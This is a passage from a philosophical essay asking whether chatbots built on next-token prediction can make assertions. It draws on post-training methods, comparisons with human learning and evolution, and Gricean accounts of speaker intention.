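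The simple conversational system puts two loops around the bare model, which gives us something whose behaviour we can describe. The inner loop draws tokens until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the system's replies.

Systems that also take in images are above it. Shanahan worried in 2022 that such a system might produce "This is a picture of a dog" because the picture contained a kennel, if kennels and dogs often appeared together in its training data. Systems at the next level can do more than output text for a reader, for instance by fetching web pages or running code. Systems with a physical or virtual body are at the top. Shanahan's example is SayCan, a robot that can deal with a spill. A language model scores how useful each possible action, such as finding a sponge, would be, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge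 which actions are feasible. The robot attempts the action with the best combination of usefulness and feasibility. Shanahan was cautious even here, because the robot used language for so little.

If the next-token prediction argument is about the bare model, its conclusion is true but not very interesting. The bare model doesn't pick tokens or produce sentences, so it has no sentence to assert. This leaves open whether a system that uses the model to produce sentences can assert them.

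The argument applies more naturally to the conversational system, which does produce sentences by picking tokens. A critic can fairly say that two loops and a random draw are not the kind of addition that turns text into assertion, much as Shanahan denied that BOT has communicative intent. But the critic then has to say what kind of addition would, and can't do that by pointing out that the core of the system predicts tokens.

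The argument fits systems with tools less well. Suppose the chatbot fetches the museum's web page before replying. Some of the tokens it produces are commands that another program carries out. If one of those commands deletes a file, the whole system has done more than produce text. This doesn't make the system a speaker, since a dishwasher also changes things around it. Shanahan holds that the language model inside such a system is still just a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before, and that only the whole system has changed. Anyone who concludes that the whole system can't perform speech acts because the language model can't must therefore assume that a system can't do what its core can't do. That is false as a general principle, since a car can steer although its engine can't.

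### Whether it is "just" a next-token predictor

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) accept in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that developers build these systems with next-token prediction, but they object to the word "just". They criticize, among other things, the 2022 wording that Shanahan now regrets.

They ask why someone who wants to know what a model *really* does should stop at tokens, when at a lower level the system only does linear algebra on arrays of numbers. A stricter critic could say that it just crunches numbers and does nothing with words. Nobody is tempted to say this, and they think the reason is that developers adjusted the weights according to how well the model predicted words, which makes it a word predictor as well as a number cruncher. But if training for one task can justify a higher-level description of the model, training for a further task might justify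 a still higher one.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the lowest-level description is true. It is less effective against a critic who accepts all the descriptions that Grzankowski, Downes and Forber offer, from number crunching to giving advice, and denies only that the system asserts anything. Such a critic needs a reason for denying this while accepting the rest, but the regress doesn't show that there is no such reason.

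Their next argument is about how things acquire new functions. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then sold it as a toy and added colours and moulds. According to Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, Play-Doh therefore *became* a toy. WD-40, by contrast, was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it to lubricate things and remove rust, but Grzankowski et al. see little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to make it better at either. So they say that WD-40 is still just a water displacer, however well it lubricates.

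The difference depends on whether a use has guided the thing's later development. This is close to the idea of a selected function, the effect that explains why a thing was selected, kept or reinforced. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh. Developers train the models further to answer questions, give advice and make jokes, so the models are now more than next-token predictors.

By the same test, a base model is like WD-40. It remains a next-token predictor even if people get good answers out of it, so the argument only helps with assistant models. What a thing does can also differ from what it is for. WD-40 loosens rusty bolts whether or not that is its function. And a thing can have the function of answering questions without performing any speech act. Publishers design pocket phrasebooks to answer travellers' questions and revise them when travellers complain, yet a phrasebook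 doesn't assert anything. To conclude that a model makes assertions because its function is to answer questions, we would need a theory on which function gives an utterance its force.

The last argument compares calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" with the gene's-eye view in biology, which treats genes as the only units that natural selection works on. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber say this view leaves too much out. Some genetic elements, for example, spread by making extra copies of themselves while damaging the genome they belong to. To understand them, a biologist has to follow selection on both the element and the whole genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, which interact with their environment and so determine how successfully their replicators get copied.

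In this analogy, tokens are like genes, and sentences and paragraphs are like the larger units that genes build. Describing how next-token prediction assembles a sentence leaves out the structure that the model has learned. The authors imagine two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone doesn't explain why the first is good at answering who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They say the explanation must also include the network of associations among tokens that each system has learned, which they call "token network mapping".

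The example is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks that models just predict tokens would explain the difference by saying that one system learned to predict texts about baseball and the other texts about baking. The comparison with evolution also relies on describing training as reinforcement, in which a model tries a response and success makes that response more likely. This fairly describes much post-training, but next-token training compares the model's probabilities with the next token in an existing text, without the model trying a response.

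Higher-level explanations can surely include information that lower-level ones leave out. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) illustrates this with a thermostat, which is "just" a strip of two metals obeying physical laws, but whose response to temperature is a real and reproducible pattern. Similarly, next-token prediction explains how a model produces its output, but doesn't make patterns in that output any less real.

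A thermostat doesn't report the temperature to anyone in the sense in which a person does. An explanation can be indispensable and still not mention a speech act. To explain why a novelist gave a character the line "The museum closes at five", we have to talk about the plot and not just the novelist's finger movements, yet the novelist hasn't asserted anything about a museum. A pattern that only illocutionary force explains would help. Suppose a system corrected its statement about closing times after learning that it was false, but left the same sentence alone when a character in a story had said it. That would be some evidence of a difference in force, whereas knowing that the system has learned a rich network of associations is not.

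### Training with no text to predict

"Trained to predict the next token" no longer accurately describes how many current models are trained. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several replies to a problem and a program checks the results. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), the model writes five replies to each problem, and a reply gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, however the rest is worded. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post about the company's coding model, describes tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The reward depends on whether the program's tests pass, so the new code doesn't have to resemble the old. Where no program can check the result,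 developers use ratings. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes using rules to check reasoning and agent tasks, and a second model to grade replies to general requests against criteria written for each prompt. None of these methods uses a reference text whose next token the model is supposed to predict.

This kind of training has grown quickly. DeepSeek put its post-training budget at over 10% of the cost of pretraining, the initial next-token stage. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. These shares don't measure how much each stage shapes a model, because reinforcement learning uses a lot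 of computing to write and grade long replies. Some post-training also still has a target for each token. Cursor, for example, sometimes trains its model to match the probabilities that the same model gives when shown a hint. But post-training can have large effects. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

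Shanahan used the Boris Frump example in 2022 to argue that his point still holds after fine-tuning, his term for post-training. He wrote that the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, only "slightly skewed". He suggested thinking of it as a base model trained on texts to which raters and users have added enough examples of what they like to outweigh the rest. It was common at the time to treat post-training as secondary. Van Dijk and colleagues, for example, set it aside in 2023 because the evidence then suggested that models learned most of their abilities in pretraining.

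The mathematics partly supports Shanahan. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives a standard objective for training with checked results, which in words is to maximise:

average reward − β × D(model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the model as it was before this stage. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training found the best possible solution, it would multiply the old probability of every correct reply by e^(1/β), leave the probabilities of wrong replies unchanged, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The result is a skewed version of the old distribution in which the correct replies keep their old proportions among themselves.

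But the skew can be large. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in 10% of its replies and β is 0.2. The multiplier is then e⁵, or about 148, and the share of correct replies rises to about 94%. DeepSeek also found that in areas such as mathematics a weak penalty, or none at all, can work better. Without the penalty, the objective makes no reference to how people write, and human text influences the model only through the weights from which training started. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that researchers still debate what reinforcement learning does to the pretrained model.

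Shanahan's larger collection of texts also makes the claim too easy to satisfy. For any device that outputs strings, we can imagine a collection of texts that it predicts well. A pocket calculator, for example, predicts the next token in a book of correct sums very well. If "predicts the next token" only means that some such collection exists, the description is true of every chatbot, but it would also be true of a machine that did make assertions.

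None of this shows that post-training turns text production into assertion. A reward for a correct final answer is not a reward for asserting it, and the test program that checks Cursor's model would accept the code from any source. But for an assistant model, the first premise should be changed to state that the system draws tokens one at a time from a distribution shaped by prediction, ratings and checked results. The second premise then has to be that nothing that produces a sentence in this way can perform a speech act, and it can no longer be defended on the grounds that a prediction is not a statement.

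## Whether explaining a sentence by prediction rules out assertion: the comparison with humans

Suppose a user asks an assistant model for the capital of Spain and it replies, "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Someone who thinks the model has asserted nothing may point out that it drew likely tokens from a distribution shaped by training on texts that contain this sentence and many like it. This seems to explain the reply without mentioning an assertion.

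Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for this superfluity version of the debunking argument. The first, *Competition*, is that accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the explanation in terms of the mind. The second, *Better Explanation*, is that the debunking explanation is the better of the two, for example because it assumes less. They claim that meeting both conditions is harder than people think, not that it is impossible. Because they are writing about mental states, the discussion below starts with the model's apparent belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain and then turns to assertion.

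### Competition and better explanation

Suppose a geography teacher gives the same answer to the same question. A physiologist could explain her speech sounds by tracing the nerve signals to the muscles of her tongue and throat. A colleague could explain them by saying that she knows the capital of Spain and wanted to help. Most people accept both explanations. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning debunks the teacher's beliefs too, or explain why a lower-level explanation rules out beliefs for the chatbot but not for the teacher.

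Some philosophers are drawn to the first option. If physical causes are enough to produce every movement of the teacher's tongue, her beliefs seem to play no part in producing them. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's response that if his wanting something doesn't literally cause him to reach for it, "it's the end of the world". In any case, the first option doesn't help someone who wants to say that teachers assert things and chatbots don't.

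Some explanations do compete. Suppose a tourist who knows no Spanish reads "Madrid es la capital de España" aloud from a phrasebook. Once we know this, we have no reason to explain her words by what she knows about Spain, because she would have read out whatever was on the page. By contrast, if the teacher had believed that the capital was Barcelona, her nerve signals would have been different too.

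We can't tell from "The system drew a likely token" which of these cases the chatbot resembles. *Are language models rational?* (2024) asks whether a model's internal states represent the world that the training texts describe, or whether the model reliably predicts text without regard to what the text means. The model predicts text either way, but only the second possibility is an alternative to belief. The paper adds that representing something isn't enough for believing it. It is a mistake to believe that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, but not to imagine it. So a model might represent Madrid as the capital without believing that it is.

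Explanations that appeal to training face a similar difficulty. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that next-token prediction on a broad collection of texts is many tasks at once. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic problem, and predicting what follows "The capital of Spain is" is presumably also a geography question. A model that learned to predict may therefore have learned some arithmetic and geography. This reply is less helpful for assertion. A system that works out the right token after "2 + 2 =" has arguably done some arithmetic, but it doesn't assert anything by working out the next word of someone else's assertion, just as a listener doesn't by silently finishing a speaker's sentence.

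If the explanations do compete, the debunker will usually appeal to parsimony, arguing that prediction already accounts for the sentence, so there is no need to assume a belief as well. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that parsimony only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and that prediction is a very uninformative explanation because it would have fitted just as well if the model had replied "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", or with a poem. They compare it to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which fits whatever people do and so doesn't help anyone predict it. But if the model believes that Madrid is the capital, we should expect it to name Madrid when someone asks in French, and to object to a table that lists Barcelona.

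Grzankowski and colleagues argue that if we expect a model to do well with familiar wordings and fail when someone changes them, our expectation comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, which is more specific than the claim that it predicts tokens. Prediction is compatible with that hypothesis and also with a general ability.

Millière and Buckner are right about this, but then belief has to explain a model's answers better than superficial pattern matching does, and pattern matching is a serious rival. Their paper describes a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving this answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother was the one who had died. Millière and Buckner also note that researchers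 can often trace a model's abilities back to its training data after the fact. It is not surprising that a model produces plausible chess moves if its training texts include thousands of games. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is surely a common sentence, so a correct answer to the plain question hardly distinguishes a belief from a stored phrase. Better Explanation therefore has to be judged case by case, using questions whose answers the model couldn't simply have copied.

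### From belief to assertion

To reach a conclusion about assertion, the debunker has to add a step:

1. Prediction explains why the model produced "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and we don't need to suppose that it had a belief or an intention.
2. So the sentence gives us no reason to think that the model had a belief or an intention.
3. Asserting requires a belief or an intention.
4. So the sentence gives us no reason to think that the model asserted anything.

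The two conditions are relevant to whether step 2 follows from step 1. Step 3 needs a theory of assertion. Assertion doesn't plausibly require belief, because liars assert things they don't believe. But many philosophers think it requires an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach a similar result less directly, by arguing that words without the right intentions express no determinate content. Even if every step holds, step 4 only removes a reason for thinking that the model asserts.

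It also matters which mental state the explanation rules out. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "Two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and according to Grzankowski and colleagues, early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. A person who makes it has matched the question to a familiar answer. This explanation competes with the explanation that she remembered the story correctly and thought about who built the Ark, but she has still told the questioner that the answer is two. Association explains why she gave that answer, but to show that she asserted nothing, one would also have to explain away her intention to answer.

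We can explain how a human sentence comes about by describing neural signals or by asking what shaped the speaker. The second approach is closer to asking how developers trained a model. Comparisons with natural selection, imitation and the brain's own predictions support different conclusions.

### Reproduction

Scott Alexander compares language models with humans at length in the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He describes several processes of optimisation, one inside another. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome can't contain a person's native vocabulary or their mother's face, so it provides ways of learning from experience, and this learning shapes the brain. Someone working on a mathematics problem isn't thinking about how to reproduce, although selection for reproduction led to the brain they are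 using. A monk can even use such a brain to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander concludes that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" are confusing levels of optimisation.

The same goes for assertion. The geography teacher can talk because talking, or the abilities behind it, helped her ancestors reproduce. She isn't trying to reproduce when she says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and nobody would infer from her evolutionary history that she has asserted nothing. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly notes that evolution maximised genetic fitness, yet people track the truth as a by-product, at least in some domains and some of the time. It suggests that a language model might also track the truth as a means to a different goal. The paper presents this as a hypothesis worth testing, and accepts that talk of beliefs may not be very useful if the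 hypothesis is false.

Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off. Evolution corresponds to the companies that design models for profit, whereas next-token prediction corresponds to learning within a single brain.

Another difference matters more for the teacher's sentence: next-token training acted on sentences about Spain, while natural selection never did. The teacher's genes help to explain why she can talk, but not why she said "Madrid" rather than "Barcelona". To explain that, we have to mention what she learned and what she wanted. In next-token training, each time a sentence about Spain came up in the training texts, the training program adjusted the weights to make those words more likely. So training comes much closer to explaining the particular sentence than evolution does, and it may leave less for a belief or an intention to explain.

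### Imitation and correction

A comparison with children does apply to particular sentences. A class of seven-year-olds may chant "Madrid is the capital of Spain" after their teacher, and the teacher corrects anyone who says "Barcelona". Probably none of the children is asserting anything yet. That evening, one child tells her grandfather that Madrid is the capital of Spain. She is now asserting it, so learning a sentence by imitation doesn't prevent a speaker from asserting it later.

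But children learn to talk from whether they manage to communicate as well as by imitation, as Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. A listener may ask "What did you say?" or shake her head, and the child can try again. A base model is trained only to predict text that someone else wrote, with feedback at every token. Large models also train on about ten trillion words, while most children hear no more than 100 million by the age of twelve. Stöpler and colleagues think interaction might account for part of this gap.

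This gives some support to the exclusion version of the argument. Someone may hold that a thing can assert only if it has a history of talking with other speakers. They can agree that the girl copied her sentence about Madrid, and add that she had already spent years telling people things and finding out whether they understood. The comparison with imitation rebuts the claim that a system that learned by copying can only copy, but it doesn't rebut this view.

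Developers could also make training more like childhood in this respect. Stöpler and colleagues built a game for two small language models, a speaker and a listener. The speaker model reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener model receives only the summary and answers a question about the passage. The better the listener's answer matches the correct one, the higher the speaker model's reward. When the researchers penalised long summaries, the speaker model began to leave out small grammatical words, as people once did in telegrams. None of the experiments improved the speaker model's grammar.

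The speaker model's reward for getting information across is only an objective, so it doesn't show that the model is being trained to assert. If we can't infer that a model doesn't assert because its objective leaves out communication, we also can't infer that it does because its objective includes it.

Stöpler and colleagues set aside models trained on human preferences, because developers use that training to make better products rather than to imitate human learning. But people's reactions do help shape models trained this way. Grzankowski and colleagues think it especially plausible that models learn to represent people's mental states at this stage, since the reward depends on an estimate of what people prefer. They make this point against Bender, Gebru and colleagues, who inferred from the training data that language models could not represent a reader's mind.

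### Predicting words while listening

According to Alexander, a closer parallel to next-token prediction is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and learns from its errors. Alexander suggests that a child learns addition partly by correctly predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he calls this an oversimplification. If the theory is right, humans assert things even though they are predictors too.

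The best-known evidence about words comes from *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022). In the first part of the study, people read a transcript of a 30-minute podcast story and guessed each word before they saw it, with 50 people guessing each of the 5,113 words. On average they were right 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". Words that were easier for people to predict were generally also easier to predict with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a correlation of 0.79.

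In the second part, nine epilepsy patients listened to the same story without being asked to predict anything. Doctors had already placed a total of 1,339 electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers and found a statistical relationship between these numbers and the patients' brain activity as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. Where GPT-2 had guessed wrongly, the activity before the word fitted the wrong guess, and the activity afterwards fitted the word the patients heard. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain spontaneously predicts upcoming words.

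Others have challenged this conclusion. "Holmes" often comes after "Sherlock", so the numbers for "Holmes" also carry information about the word before it, which the listener has just heard. A statistical analysis might therefore seem to find a prediction in the brain where there is none. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They found the same apparent signs of prediction in recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Then they replaced the brain activity with the sound of the speech, which can't predict anything, and found the signs there too. They got the same result with the podcast from the original study. Two ways of correcting for the relationships between neighbouring words didn't remove the effect.

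Schönmann and colleagues object to this particular method, not to the claim that the brain predicts words, and they cite many studies in which brain responses and reading times vary with how predictable a word is. In a commentary on their work, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) adds that such methods find only correlations and calls for experiments that test causes directly. The brain may well predict words, but the 2022 recordings are weaker evidence for this than they first seemed. The guessing results still stand, although they only show what people can do when asked.

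A bigger problem for the comparison is that the patients were listening rather than speaking. A patient whose brain anticipates the word "monkeys" in a podcast isn't asserting anything about monkeys. If the study bears on assertion at all, it is an example of prediction without assertion. To refute the argument's second premise, we would need examples of people asserting things by picking likely words.

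*A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* examines brain activity in both speakers and listeners during natural conversations. In the speaker's brain, activity related to a word was easiest to predict about 300 milliseconds before the word began, and in the listener's, about 250 milliseconds after. The speaker's timing is what we would expect if people prepare words before saying them, but it doesn't show that they choose words for being likely.

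Goldstein and colleagues don't treat people and models as equivalent. They think the brain probably has objectives besides prediction, and they write that language models cannot think or understand and "simply echo the statistics of their input". The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a system can assert even if word prediction is among its basic operations, and it doesn't show that prediction alone is enough for assertion.

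### The exam candidate

People who choose their words by prediction are easier to find in exams. Suppose a candidate has to name the capital of Spain. She has no opinion about the answer, but she predicts from the examiner's old marking schemes that the examiner wants "Madrid". If she then writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", does she assert it?

An exam candidate who doesn't know the capital of Spain, but writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" because she predicts that it is the expected answer, may not be asserting it. The examiner already knows the capital, and she only wants the examiner to believe that she knows it too. If assertion requires an intention to make someone believe what the sentence says, she hasn't asserted anything. But neither has a candidate who knows the capital and writes the same sentence to show it. On this view, the exam setting prevents both candidates from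 asserting, whether or not they used prediction.

Or perhaps she does assert it. She has answered a question with a declarative sentence under her own name, and if it is false, she can't keep her mark by saying it was only a prediction. On this view the candidate at the next desk also asserts his or her answer, so the prediction again makes no difference.

We can test this with an example that doesn't involve an examination. Suppose a tour guide tells visitors whatever she predicts they expect to hear, and so tells them that Madrid is the capital of Spain. If they find out how she decides what to say, they can complain that she told them this without caring whether it was true. Their complaint only makes sense if she did tell them that Madrid is the capital.

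People can choose a sentence by predicting what someone wants and still assert it. The prediction explains how an exam candidate decides what to write, but it doesn't settle whether she asserts it. But she also understands the sentence, knows that the examiner will take it as her answer, and wants the mark, which may not be true of a language model. A candidate who knows no Hungarian, and copies out a sentence in a Hungarian exam because it appeared in every old marking scheme, is much more like Austin's pupil reading Latin aloud, and it is doubtful that he asserts it.

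Both candidates predict, so we can't tell which of them a model resembles just because it predicts. An assistant model is closer to either candidate than a base model is, since its training rewards replies that raters prefer, while a base model has learned how texts continue, regardless of what people want from them.

### How much the comparison proves

In one common form, the argument is that a system doesn't assert anything because the process that shaped it selected for something else. By the same reasoning, humans don't assert anything, since natural selection favoured reproduction. But humans do, so the inference is invalid, and what a process selects for doesn't by itself determine what the resulting system does.

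The comparison with humans removes one reason for believing the argument's second premise, but it doesn't refute the premise. The revised premise is about anything that draws tokens one at a time from a distribution shaped by prediction, ratings and checked results. People would be a counterexample only if they produced their sentences in that way, and the appeals to evolution, imitation and prediction in the brain don't show that they do. The comparison also gives no positive reason to think that models assert, because natural selection shaped oak trees, which don't assert anything, as well as speakers.

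A critic can also answer the challenge from Grzankowski and colleagues to explain why debunking works for models but not for people, by pointing out that we have evidence of human communicative intentions that doesn't come from sentences. According to *An Interactive View on the Development of Deictic Pointing in Infancy*, a review of research on pointing, twelve-month-olds point more at an object when an adult is looking for it and didn't see where it went. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, Tauzin, Call and Gergely (2024) asked 18-month-olds to point at an object they wanted. When a different object stood in the way, the infants changed how they pointed so that their partner wouldn't pick the wrong one. They also adjusted their pointing to whether the partner knew where the object was. *Growing Communicators*, a 2026 study of toddlers, describes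 how researchers have extended their work from infants' requests and shared interest to seeking and giving information.

If someone explains away a person's sentence, we still have other grounds for thinking that people try to inform one another. But for a model that only produces text, explaining away its sentences leaves us little evidence except what researchers can find inside the network. This is a good reply because it provides the kind of difference that Grzankowski and colleagues asked for, and it makes the superfluity version more reasonable for models than for people. However, a lack of independent evidence for an intention doesn't show that there is none.

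Sentences can also be good evidence without any pointing. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagines writing to a pen-pal for a lifetime without ever meeting. We would infer from the letters alone that the pen-pal had a mind. Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to drop that conclusion just because the pen-pal turned out to be a machine. The critic's best answer is that we should drop it because of what the machine learned from.

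### Copying the outward form of assertion

A sentence in the form of an assertion is usually good evidence that someone has asserted something, but it is weaker evidence when it comes from a system trained to match the form of human assertions. Similarly, black and yellow stripes usually indicate that an insect can sting, but they are a poor sign in hoverflies, which have no sting, because selection favoured hoverflies that looked like wasps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about consciousness, arguing that a model's descriptions of experiences, however convincing, are not even initial evidence that it has them, because imitating human language is "precisely what LLMs are trained to do".

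This is also what is wrong with the comparison with evolution. Next-token training scores a model on how closely its words match a record of other people's assertions. Selection among human speakers didn't depend on such a match, though it may have favoured them for what they achieved by speaking.

A little probability theory shows how much this weakens the evidence:

odds after seeing the sentence = odds before × P(sentence, if the model asserts) / P(sentence, if it only produces text)

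Suppose a model that asserts would answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain" with probability 0.98, and a model that merely produces text would do so with probability 0.95. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.03, so someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should now give assertion a probability of about 51%. If the system had never encountered human language, the second probability would be tiny, and the same sentence would be strong evidence for assertion. Training on text brings the ratio close to one but not below it, so the sentence becomes weak evidence for assertion, not evidence against it.

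A well-known case shows that a reply in the form of an assertion can be weak evidence for what it states. David Chalmers's *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) discusses Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that he had detected sentience in LaMDA 2, one of the company's language models. Lemoine relied heavily on the model's own reports. When he asked whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, the reply was yes. Reed Berkowitz then put the question to GPT-3, another model, with "sentient" changed to "not sentient". On different runs, the reply was an agreement that it wasn't sentient, a claim that it was, or a question about what he meant. Chalmers gives such reports little weight, partly because they change so easily and partly because the training texts are full of people talking about consciousness.

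Chalmers also describes a test for machine consciousness by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Ed Turner. It examines how a system talks about consciousness when it has not been trained on such talk. A similar test for assertion would be hard to build, because developers might be able to filter discussions of consciousness out of the training texts, but filtering out all assertions would leave hardly any prose. A test that holds the words fixed, such as the one with the museum's closing times in fact and in fiction, avoids this problem.

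The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models aren't literally like this, since they produce text that doesn't occur in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But the objection that models merely copy the form of assertions doesn't depend on memorising. A model can learn the general pattern of an assertion and apply it to new subjects, and the result will look like an assertion whether or not it is one.

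Grzankowski and colleagues accept the objection in one area, first-person reports of experience. They concede that training on such reports plausibly gives a complete explanation of how models come to produce them, and that this explanation competes with the explanation that the models really have experiences. One might therefore expect them to say the same about "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

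Whether the concession carries over depends partly on what helps a system predict text. A model can learn how people write about toothache without having toothache, and it is hard to see how having one would help. But a model that knows Madrid is the capital of Spain can use this to predict many different texts, so training might produce a representation of that fact. Grzankowski and colleagues instead distinguish mental states by how much it takes to have them. On some accounts, a belief or desire is just an internal state with the right content and causal role, and they think a model might have one. Conscious experience seems to them to require much more.

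Representing a guidebook writer's intention to inform readers may help a model predict what the writer will say next, but it isn't clear that having that intention would help. An informative sentence from a base model may therefore be about as weak a sign of an intention to inform as the model's complaint about toothache would be of pain. Assistant models are a harder case because their training rewards helpful replies, and something that works like an intention to inform might be a means of getting those rewards. Even so, we couldn't tell from the form of a reply that the model had acquired such an intention.

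The concession applies fully to what models say about their own speech acts. People often write "I'm telling you this in all sincerity", so a model can learn to produce this sentence in the same way that it learns to produce "I feel happy", and the two should be treated as equally weak evidence.

The objection from copied form is strongest if asserting requires a communicative intention. If asserting depends instead on the reply's purpose, or on the rules that apply to it, explaining how the model learned the wording doesn't rule out that the reply is an assertion.

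## If assertion requires intentions and beliefs

Many philosophers think that asserting a sentence, unlike merely producing it, requires the speaker to have certain mental states. The best-known account of these states comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, and several arguments that language models can't assert anything build on it.

### What a speaker has to intend

In *Meaning* (1957), Grice asked what it takes for a person to mean something. Spots can mean measles without anyone meaning anything by them, but when three rings of a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, someone is using them to say so. Intending to make someone believe something, which was Grice's first suggestion, is not enough. *Are conversational large language models speakers?* (Piwek, 2024) repeats Grice's counterexample, in which a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective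 will suspect B. The man intends to produce a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, and his plan works only if the detective doesn't see through it.

It isn't enough to add that the audience should recognise the intention. Suppose a father leaves some china that his daughter has broken where his wife will see it. He may be happy for her to realise that he wants her to know. But she learns about the china from the pieces, whatever she thinks he wants. Grice therefore ended up with three intentions, which a university handout, *Grice on Meaning*, sets out. A speaker who means that p intends:

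1. that the hearer believe that p;
2. that the hearer recognise this first intention;
3. that the hearer come to believe that p by recognising it.

The woman at the window who says "It's raining" to her friend has all three. The exam candidates don't fit the account as easily because they weren't trying to teach the examiner anything, so it may need some adjustment even for humans.

An asserter may have to be the kind of thing that has beliefs, even though liars assert things they don't believe. In *Deciding to believe*, Bernard Williams (1973) described an imaginary machine as making assertions, then partly withdrew that description. His reason, which Williams and Bayne quote, was that our concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". A broken thermometer may show the wrong temperature, but it can't register 30 degrees and decide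 to show 20. On this view, an asserter needs beliefs and some control over whether its words match them.

Training is not part of either account. Under both, we would have to treat two systems alike if they answered a visitor with the same beliefs and intentions, even if one had learned by predicting text and the other by talking to people. The training objective is only evidence about which states a system has. Similarly, someone who grew up where nobody spoke Hungarian probably doesn't speak it, but we would find out by asking her to say something in Hungarian.

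Grice's conditions may look too sophisticated even for people, who rarely think about nested intentions before they speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that communicative intentions can be implicit. An implicit intention is a connection between what a speaker represents and what she does, even if she can't put it into words. On this view, a speaker intends to assert that p if her thought that p explains what she says.

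This makes the requirement easier for people to meet, and perhaps for language models too. Suppose a model represents Madrid as the capital of Spain and this representation explains its reply. Anyone who accepts implicit intentions then needs a further reason to deny that the model intended to assert that Madrid is the capital. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have one, because they think a model trained only on text can't refer to Madrid.

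### Goals of one's own

Some philosophers argue that language models can't have intentions of any kind. Williams and Bayne cite Reto Gubelmann, who published a case based on Kant in 2024. It has four premises:

- Performing a speech act is a way of acting, since people speak in order to inform, warn, amuse and so on.
- Acting requires intentions, and intentions require goals that are the agent's own.
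- An artefact has no goals of its own, only purposes that people give it.
- A language model is an artefact.

A language model therefore performs no speech acts. Gubelmann contrasts artefacts with organisms. Even a bacterium works to keep itself alive, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas a watch that shows the right time serves only its makers' purpose.

Gubelmann also offers a test for whether something has goals of its own. If it does, we can distinguish between it malfunctioning and it doing the wrong thing on purpose. A police officer who writes down the wrong number plate may have misread it, or she may want to get the driver into trouble. If a chatbot gives hopeless advice about hunting deer, Gubelmann thinks we can only say that it malfunctioned, because it makes no sense to ask whether it was trying to protect the deer.

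Only the premise that artefacts have no goals of their own concerns training, and it doesn't depend on next-token prediction. If developers trained a model with an objective that rewarded it for informing people, they would still have chosen that objective, and Gubelmann's conclusion would be the same. Gubelmann thinks that the way models learn makes them a little like organisms, because a network develops much of its internal organisation without anyone designing it.

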